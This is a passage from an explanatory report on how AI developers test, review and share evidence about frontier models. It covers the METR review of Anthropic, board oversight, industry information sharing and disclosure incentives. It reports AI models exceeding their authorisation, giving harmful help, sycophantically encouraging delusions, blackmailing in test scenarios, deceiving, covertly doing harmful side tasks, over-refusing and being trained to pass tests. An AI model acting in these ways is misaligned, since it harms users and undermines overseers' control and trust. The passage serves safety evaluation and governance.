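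Anthropic had used a majority rule for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold if most surveyed employees thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Under such a rule, Opus 4.6 would have passed on the first answers, before anyone sent a message.

A majority is a poor test here. If a quarter of well-placed employees believe that a model can replace their junior colleagues, there is a substantial chance that they are right. Under the first set of assumptions above, four yeses out of 16 would raise the probability from 5 to 46 per cent. Wrongly judging a model safe may also be much worse than raising a false alarm, and only the few people who have pushed the model hardest may see the signs of danger. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that these people may not mention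 what they know in a group, which is a good reason to survey them separately.

Anthropic now depends less on this question. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of each later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the research threshold. Its policy now also sets a different threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

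In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and use it three times as efficiently, so they advance by a factor of 9. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, a factor of 81. Anthropic can compare the speed of progress with its own records, so it relies less on what employees imagine a model might do. It still has to judge what caused the acceleration, and by the time anyone can measure a doubling, the models responsible may have been in use for months. METR recommended watching for earlier signs, such as how efficiently developers train their models and how much they spend on research.

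### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought the risk report didn't provide enough evidence for this, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because people had been using the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science.

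That second piece of evidence didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release Opus 4.6. METR began its official review on 6 March, after the model had gone on sale, and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. The review could still improve the next survey.

METR also questioned two steps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would be able to automate it before, for example, work on weapons. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. It also pointed out that a model doesn't have to automate all of AI research to be dangerous. If models did the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

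Better polling wouldn't fix these faults in the reasoning. Even if all 16 employees had been right about whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic would have learned little about a model that makes every senior researcher much faster.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but it allowed METR to publish it and removed nothing.

### A release that internal tests stopped

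The clearest public example of internal tests stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI attributed the decision to needing more time to meet its safety standards.

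The fault was in how the model behaved as well as what it could do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff can argue that a model is safe because it consistently understands and follows instructions, even vague ones. A model that exceeds its authority undermines that argument, and the SAG would then have to look for other protections, such as monitoring the model or limiting its access to tools.

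OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how it reached the decision, so outsiders don't know which tests the model failed or by how much, whether the SAG recommended holding it back, whether anyone wanted to release it anyway, or what part the board's committee played. Under the framework, the final choice belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, who may have followed unanimous advice or overruled a divided panel.

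The missing details affect how much one can learn from the case. OpenAI was already under pressure after the Hugging Face breach, and another incident would have been damaging. A process that stops a release under those conditions might not stop one when a rival is about to launch and nobody outside is watching. The case does show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes give up a planned launch because of their own staff's tests. Outsiders don't know how often they have gone ahead despite a warning, because a company has little reason to announce that.

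### Should the advisers' verdict be binding?

OpenAI's leaders can ignore the SAG, while Google DeepMind's councils can, on paper, prevent a release. The argument for giving advisers that power is that executives are responsible for revenue as well as safety, so they may overestimate the harm from a delay relative to the harm from an accident. California's attorney general alleged in November's lawsuit that OpenAI had an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. No court has ruled on the allegation, but the same commercial pressures exist at every frontier developer.

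The main counterargument is that advisers make mistakes too. Suppose 1,000 models come up for release, and 100 of them are dangerous. The advisers object to 70 of the dangerous models and 90 of the 900 safe ones.

| What an objection does | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back for good |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overrule half of the objections, at random | 65 | 45 |
| It blocks the release | 30 | 90 |
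| It delays the release for further tests, which are right 90% of the time | 37 | 9 |

Compared with advice that managers overrule half the time, binding advice stops 35 more dangerous releases and blocks 45 more safe ones. Binding advice is the better choice if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 1.3 times as bad as holding back a safe one, a threshold that catastrophic risks easily meet. Non-binding advice would do better than this comparison suggests if managers tend to overrule mistaken objections, since they may know about a new safeguard or a flaw in the tests, and worse if they overrule objections mainly when a launch is worth a lot of money.

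A temporary block does much better than a permanent one in this example, although another 81 safe models reach the public late. The temporary block works only if further tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If those tests were no better than guesswork, half of the 70 dangerous models would still be released, and the delay would have achieved no more than the managers did.

Binding power could also change what the advisers say. Reviewers who can only advise risk little by mentioning a weak suspicion. They may want to be more certain before speaking if their objection would stop a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, and managers would have a stronger reason to appoint people who rarely object. Because OpenAI's leaders choose the SAG's members every year, a binding vote would achieve little unless someone else appointed the members or they served longer terms.

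In their work on AI ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues treated whether a board's decisions are binding as one of several connected design choices, along with its membership, legal structure and resources. Meta has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, and it funds the board through a separate trust. But the board rules on posts one at a time, usually after they have appeared, and a mistake about one post does limited damage. A panel that approves AI models has to decide before release, using evidence that the company controls.

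A compromise would let the chief executive overrule the advisers only in writing, with reasons, and only after the board had seen both the objection and the reply. Directors are legally responsible for the company, so they would keep the final say. OpenAI already documents the SAG's reasoning and lets its board reverse decisions, so the main change would be to send every overruled objection to the board automatically. Currently, the board's committee has to know about an objection before it can ask about it.

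Internal auditors could check whether the written record is accurate, without voting on releases. In most large companies, they are employees who examine how the business controls its risks and report to a board committee instead of to the managers whose work they examine. An auditor with the 16 original survey forms could have noticed in an afternoon that one answer was missing, whereas METR's finding came after the model was on sale. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, and Anthropic followed a procedure when it surveyed its staff. To catch the missing answer, the reviewer would also have to compare the published conclusion with the raw results.

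## How developers exchange evidence with each other

Developers can't demand raw test results from a rival, as an internal auditor can, so what they know about each other's unreleased models depends mostly on what each company chooses to share. OpenAI learned how little other companies could choose to share when it released a language model called GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

### GPT-2 and the missing information

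OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, to invent news stories, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

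OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. Its staff watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but making little progress towards it. Under legal agreements with OpenAI, four American research groups studied questions such as how easily the model's text could deceive readers. The standard agreement required a partner to report on its work every four weeks and to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

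OpenAI had no arrangement for exchanging evidence with others building similar models. Before announcing GPT-2, it didn't know whether other labs would soon publish something comparable, and afterwards it was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts". Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University each reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible.

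OpenAI needed to know how many groups were working on copies of its model because of the unilateralist's curse. If each group had a 20 per cent chance of publishing within nine months, the chance that nobody did so would be 80 per cent with one group but only 11 per cent with ten. OpenAI's staff could not have learned which figure applied by testing their own model, however well they tested it.

Solaiman and colleagues accepted that researchers have legitimate reasons to keep unpublished work private. But they urged AI organisations to experiment with ways of communicating with each other, because the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what others decide.

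### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six years later, the main American developers set up a formal channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) reports that all the forum's member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier AI. The forum had already helped researchers at one company notify those at others, for example when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

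By May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were sharing information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among them. The information-sharing agreement covers three kinds of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
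|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, or poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or acting without human control |

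Members may use what they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include designing tests, improving safeguards, detecting attackers and creating training data that corrects a known fault. Without such limits, a company that warned its rivals about a dangerous new ability might also help them build it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The forum said the information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it described the results as "concrete safety and security improvements".

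Neither document gives the number of items shared, names the contributors or identifies a model that a company changed as a result. An outsider can't tell whether six companies regularly send each other their most worrying findings, or whether one or two contribute most of the material. Some secrecy is necessary, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the forum could publish yearly totals for each category, and how long members took to share their findings, without revealing the contents.

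### No duty to share before a release

The Frontier Model Forum's published descriptions of information sharing don't tie it to a release date. A member that finds a dangerous ability in a model a week before launch can tell the others immediately, months later or not at all. The forum distinguishes this sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a particular event, generally because a law or an agreement requires it.

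Because sharing is voluntary, members can infer little from another member's silence. Suppose developer B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that developer A has found a serious fault in a training method they both use. If A always shared such findings, B could lower its estimate to zero after hearing nothing. If A shared only half of them, B could lower it only to about 5 per cent. B would need to know how often A shares such findings to choose between these estimates.

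Weak warnings are harder to share. In the earlier example, the gap in developer A's logs and developer B's unexplained test failure pointed strongly to a shared flaw only when combined. The forum's definition of a vulnerability probably covers such a flaw, but neither developer yet had good reason to think it existed. An engineer who sends jailbreaks to rivals as part of the job may never think to tell them about a gap in the logs. The forum recognises that near misses and other early signs can matter for safety, and recommends voluntary channels for sharing them.

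The forum also recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme should not require companies to report the same facts to a regulator. It argues that companies would otherwise share less. This is plausible, but the rule could leave six companies aware of a hazard that no government knows about. The forum's members would benefit from the rule, so its advice on this point deserves more scrutiny than its technical guidance.

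In 2023, experts already supported sharing security information more than notifying rival labs. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices. Nobody who answered disagreed that developers should share security information across the industry. "Notify other labs" had the lowest average support, 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. About 42 per cent agreed with it, 13 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Support for letting other labs scrutinise a developer's work was only slightly higher, averaging 0.7.

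### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In a joint exercise in June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 under almost the same title. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

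The two companies tested each other's models through the ordinary public API rather than through consumer products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the other's tests. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings.

Anthropic concentrated on what a model might do in difficult, artificial situations. In its largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that would help with almost any request played the users and invented the surroundings. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, starting from 250 written scenarios. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging, and researchers read some of them.

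GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks or making drugs. A simple, direct request was often enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but usually needed a more elaborate excuse before it would help, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model questioned a user's apparent delusions at first but began to encourage them after several more messages.

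OpenAI tested whether models put their developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or deceived people. It tested for deception with 13 artificial tasks, running each 100 times. In one, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and later has a strong reason to break the promise. In another, it is given an impossible programming job and may falsely claim to have finished. On average, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least often.

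Some of the main figures from the two reports are as follows.

| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Blackmail in a modified fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models |
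| Declining factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Up to 70% for the Claude models |
| Questions about music, without web access | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 declined 62% and got half of the rest right; Claude Sonnet 4 declined 81% and got a quarter right |

A test of 100 runs can easily miss rare behaviour, which matters for a service that handles millions of requests. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, the test has a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

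Neither company considered any of the models severely misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departed drastically from what its developers intended. Bowman and colleagues said they were not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, and were somewhat reassured that people had already been using them for months.

### How far to trust a rival's tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against using their figures to rank the models, mainly because each company had built its tests around its own models. OpenAI had written most of its deception tasks to catch its smaller reasoning models. To test conflicts between instructions, it replayed conversations that human testers had designed to trip up particular models. The Claude models did very well, but the testers might have found different weaknesses if they had attacked Claude directly. Tests built for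 one company's models often miss faults that only the rival's models have, although they are good at detecting faults that both companies' models share.

Unfamiliarity with the other developer's models caused other errors. In Anthropic's largest test, the models had to use software tools by writing special text, a method Anthropic had optimised for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. GPT-4o and o3 then made obvious mistakes with the tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Claude appeared much better at secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside an innocent one, but Bowman and colleagues thought most of the gap came from the testing software, which didn't preserve the private reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns. They also had to leave out tests that required reading that reasoning. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and its report quotes several passages.

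Automatic grading was unreliable too. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a supposed landlord asked how to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities without saying so. Claude Opus 4 ignored the request and listed lawful criteria that apply to every tenant. The grader counted this as a failure because it wasn't a plain refusal. After reading many such answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test came from grading errors.

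The choice of test could also change which model looked best. In most of Anthropic's tests, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. But when Anthropic let a different AI investigator choose its own lines of attack in 50 sessions with each model, o3 was no better than the Claude models at resisting requests for harmful help.

Two companies can still learn more than one if their tests miss different faults. Suppose a developer's own tests find 20 faults in a model, a rival's find 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The rival found half of the developer's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults in the model, its 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together the companies found 25, so about five remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The method underestimates the total if both companies test for the same things, and the two reports describe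 types of behaviour that would be hard to count this way.

OpenAI's comments suggest that Anthropic's findings overlapped considerably with its own work. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic's tests identified generally matched its research priorities, and that it had already found similar results about the strength of its reasoning models. It considered Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those for whistleblowing and spiritual language, useful as further confirmation.

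### Too late for the models they tested

Customers could already use all six models when the tests began, so the results couldn't inform the decision to release them, though they could have informed the release of some successors. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August and reported that it was less sycophantic and better at resisting misuse, but it attributed these improvements largely to its own work. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's findings. When it later tested Claude Opus 4.1, it found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Neither company identified a release that it had delayed or changed because of the exercise.

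The stress-testing agreement that the two companies were negotiating in the autumn of 2026 would have had the same limitation, since the reported terms excluded unreleased models. A developer has obvious reasons not to give a competitor access to an unreleased model, but it can run the competitor's tests on that model itself.

Bowman and colleagues preferred this approach for most purposes. They expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. Anthropic was therefore publishing several of its tests for others to use. OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward to run but thought more standardised testing software would make it easier to repeat.

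Developers can run shared tests before a release, but their rivals may never see the results. Published tests can also leak into training data. Sharing tests privately through the Frontier Model Forum reduces this risk. The Forum's rules allow members to use shared information in their own evaluations, so a company could send a new test to five rivals and ask them to run it before their next launches. The rivals would be free to ignore the request or keep a bad result to themselves.

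### A joint board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board that was supposed to review AI systems before release. The companies are partners as well as competitors, and Microsoft used GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing. Madhyamam Online describes the board in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026.

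According to that investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The users didn't know they were trying an unreleased model.

The incident came up again in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, leaving after the company disbanded her team, which was preparing for more advanced AI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

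*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell thought the model posed no huge risk but wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* adds that Altman did not share information about the Indian test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in the account the article summarises. Campbell and the *New Yorker* agree that the test came before the board's review, but they may be drawing on the same knowledge inside OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent accounts.

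If the accounts are right, the board had no practical way to stop Microsoft from putting the model into its own search engine. In the earlier model of independent estimates, each company wrongly favours a harmful release (V* = −1) 16 per cent of the time, and both favour it only 2.5 per cent of the time. If Microsoft can go ahead without the board's agreement, the chance that a harmful release goes ahead returns to 16 per cent, and the board can reduce it only by persuading Microsoft to change its mind.

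OpenAI could have made it harder for Microsoft to skip the review by controlling access to the model. It could have kept the model on its own computers until the board approved it, or given Microsoft a version that worked only for testers. However, a commercial partner might have refused such terms.

### What competition law allows

Partners can agree in a contract to review a product together. Competitors who want to coordinate their releases are also constrained by competition law, called antitrust law in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The European Union has a similar ban but exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. Competitors can still talk to each other under both laws, but the legal risk depends heavily on what they discuss.

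| What two developers do | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share a hazard | One warns the other about a jailbreak that may work on both companies' models | Usually low, if they leave out commercial information |
| Share launch plans | One tells the other that its next model will come out in March | Higher, because the other can adjust its own plans |
| Agree to delay | Both promise to release nothing before June | Highest, because customers lose a choice they would have had |

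Warnings about hazards are the easiest kind of evidence to defend sharing under antitrust law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing information about cyberattacks, if the sharing was properly designed, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning should apply to information about many jailbreaks and other attacks on AI models, although the statement wasn't written with AI in mind.

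Launch plans are more sensitive, because a developer that knows its rival will release nothing until June can raise its prices or put less effort into its own product. But OpenAI lacked this sort of information in 2019, when it couldn't find out who else was about to publish a model like GPT-2. One solution is for developers to send their plans to an independent body, which could warn them about a shared hazard without revealing anyone's dates.

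An agreement to delay is riskier still, even if the companies' motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and it left any change in competition policy to Congress.

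Companies can also use cooperation on safety to delay improvements. In 1969 the US government accused the country's main car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment under cover of a joint research programme. The manufacturers settled the case without admitting guilt. If AI developers agreed on which safeguards to adopt and when, they could similarly remove the pressure to outdo one another on safety.

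Developers still have several lawful ways to slow down. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. American companies can lobby together for a law requiring everyone to wait, or ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. It is less clear how a court would treat a promise to hold back only models that fail a shared safety test. The developers' case would be stronger if the test were objective, outsiders had helped to write it and any competitor could take it on equal terms.

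The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. The agreement's scope is consistent with that aim, because its three categories include no launch dates or commercial terms. But without launch dates, the agreement doesn't solve OpenAI's problem with GPT-2, because a member can learn that a rival has found a dangerous ability without learning whether the rival intends to release a model that has it.

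In September 2026, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on their planned standards body, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for guardrails and saw the dispute as one about which companies would draw up the rules, which would have a say in them and which would benefit. Cohere and the three larger companies all have a commercial interest in how that dispute is settled.

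### The Paris call

Two months later, Cohere signed the "Paris call", a declaration on AI safety, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The declaration came out of a meeting on 9 November, when French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the Paris call involves governments and is open to any company.

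Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's list of signatories. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which ran the expert panels on cyberattacks.

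The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to accountability across the industry, and to developing systems for sharing information and giving early warning. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when something goes wrong, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit.

The governments of the United States and China have not signed, and neither have Google and Meta. Amazon is not on the Canadian list either, so only three of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange have joined. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the original signatories.

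Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement sets no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no penalties for breaking them. The announcement also envisages a public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results. That could give outsiders more information than the Frontier Model Forum has published, depending on who decides what counts as sensitive.

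Macron described the promise more narrowly, as better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces. Such an alert comes too late to prevent the first accident, but it could reach other developers before they release models with the same fault. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, for example, a prompt alert with technical details would have let other developers check their own test systems for the same weakness. For alerts to be useful in release decisions, the signatories would have to agree on how serious an incident must be, how quickly a company must report it and which competitors must receive the details.

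## Why developers withhold or shade what they know

Warning schemes like those of the Frontier Model Forum and the Paris call depend on companies volunteering bad news about their own models. In 1981 two economists showed that companies will disclose bad news voluntarily if outsiders know they have it and can check it. AI safety tests often don't meet those conditions.

### When silence gives a developer away

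In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and can't lie about the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, if the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six.

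The same reasoning applies to a safety test with scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), all equally likely. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish. The average among those still silent would then be 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the average keeps halving until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing.

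Paul Milgrom reached the same result independently that year. Grossman assumed a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers, so the result doesn't depend on rivalry or reputation. If it held for AI, a law against false statements would be enough to get developers to publish their test results, without a law requiring them to.

### When outsiders don't know whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often keep quiet even when an announcement wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. He explained that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news. Smith sets out this explanation with proofs in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

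Let q be the chance that a developer has results, and T the score below which it stays silent. A share 1 − q of developers have no results, and their models would score 0.5 on average. A further share, qT, have results below T and hide them, and their average score is T/2. Outsiders can't tell these developers apart, so they assume that a silent developer has the average score of both groups combined:

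[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT]

A developer that scores exactly T is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average must equal T. Rearranging gives

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q))

If q is 50 per cent, T is 0.707 ÷ 1.707, or 0.41. If q is 90 per cent, T is 0.316 ÷ 1.316, or 0.24.

| Chance that a developer has results | Developers stay silent below | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a bad result |
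|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When testing is rare, outsiders can infer little from a developer's silence, so a silent developer with a score of 0.1 can pass for one with 0.41. As testing becomes routine, fewer developers stay silent, and outsiders have more reason to suspect those that do.

Many AI companies can still benefit from this doubt. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results on release. A customer can't tell from the other nine companies' silence whether they ran the tests. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, so the other three companies' results didn't fully meet Grossman's requirement that people can check what a seller tells them.

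A developer can reduce the doubt by promising in advance to share its results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on such promises. Scores ranged from 0 to 77 per cent, with Anthropic highest, Microsoft at 64 and Google DeepMind at 43. These scores measure what the companies' policies promise, and a company may share more or less in practice.

### Lying, selecting, testing weakly and not looking

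Outsiders can end up with a false picture even if a developer never makes a false statement.

| What the developer does | Example | Is its statement true? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | It reports that a model refused a request that the model in fact answered | No | The test transcripts |
| Reports selectively | It publishes the best of five results | Yes | A full list of the tests it ran |
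| Tests weakly | It gives up after three attempts to bring out a dangerous ability | Yes | A record of how hard the testers tried |
| Doesn't look | It never tests for an ability that would be awkward to find | Yes | A list of tests it could have run |

Selective reporting can greatly inflate a score. If a developer runs five independent tests whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the five will average 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a single test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for describing AI tests, asks whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and what the developer has done about "file-drawer" risks, meaning the risk that unwelcome results go unreported.

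Weak testing is harder to detect because it leaves no hidden result to find. If a dangerous ability appears in one attempt out of ten, testers who make three attempts will miss it 73 per cent of the time, while those who make 50 will almost always find it. Testers who missed it could truthfully report seeing no sign of it. A developer can also train a model to pass particular tests, which Shevlane and colleagues compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

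In Dye's model, a developer has no reason to avoid testing, because it can always hide a bad result. If q is 50 per cent, outsiders will assume that a developer that publishes nothing has a score of 0.41. If the developer tests in private and publishes only scores above 0.41, outsiders will rate it 0.59 on average.

A developer may prefer not to test a model when a bad result would have consequences even if it stayed secret. Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 million dollars to its developer, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and will cause an accident costing the developer 60 million and other people far more. Releasing it untested is worth 82 million to the developer on average. If the developer's policy is to halt dangerous releases, and a test would reliably identify them, testing first is worth only 70 million. A developer that expected to pay the full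 cost of an accident, including the harm to other people, would test.

A developer can run weak tests without acting in bad faith. The testers may have run out of time or not thought of a particular danger. An outsider who sees only the published result can't tell these cases from deliberate neglect.

### Claims that nobody can check

Some statements, such as an executive's assurance that the safety staff are comfortable with a launch, come with no evidence that an outsider can examine. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from them.

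Suppose a developer privately knows its model's safety score, and a regulator will set restrictions to match the score it believes the model has. The developer would like slightly looser restrictions, suited to a score 0.1 higher than the true one. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because a developer whose model scores 0.5 would claim 0.6.

A vague claim can still be honest. Suppose the developer says only "poor" or "good", and the regulator takes "poor" to mean a score from 0 to 0.3, averaging 0.15, and "good" to mean a score from 0.3 to 1, averaging 0.65. A developer that scores exactly 0.3 wants to be treated as a 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Developers with lower scores prefer to say "poor" and those with higher scores "good", so both tell the truth.

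If the developer wanted to be treated as 0.02 safer than it was, it could credibly use up to five grades. If the gap were 0.25 or more, the regulator would learn nothing from any claim. The model also assumes that a developer with a very unsafe product doesn't want the regulator to think it perfectly safe, perhaps because an accident would ruin the company too. A developer that always wanted the loosest restrictions would say "good" whatever its score.

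This gives outsiders a reason to be wary of precise but unverifiable claims about risk, such as "less than 0.1 per cent". The public could not verify OpenAI and Anthropic's assurance in December that their encryption findings posed no immediate threat, although the US government could ask for details.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The most obvious motive is money. A bad result shortly before a launch can delay sales or drive customers to a competitor. The *Transparency Index* notes that companies benefit from publishing capability scores, which make their products look better than their rivals', whereas reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits from people who are harmed. A developer may therefore disclose less about its model's risks than about its capabilities.

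Trade secrets give developers a motive to withhold even good results, since a detailed safety report may reveal how they trained the model. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure has a fixed cost. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 from its safety score, those scoring below 0.2 stay silent, even though everyone knows they have results. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a reason why managers reveal only part of what they know, even when they could prove all of it.

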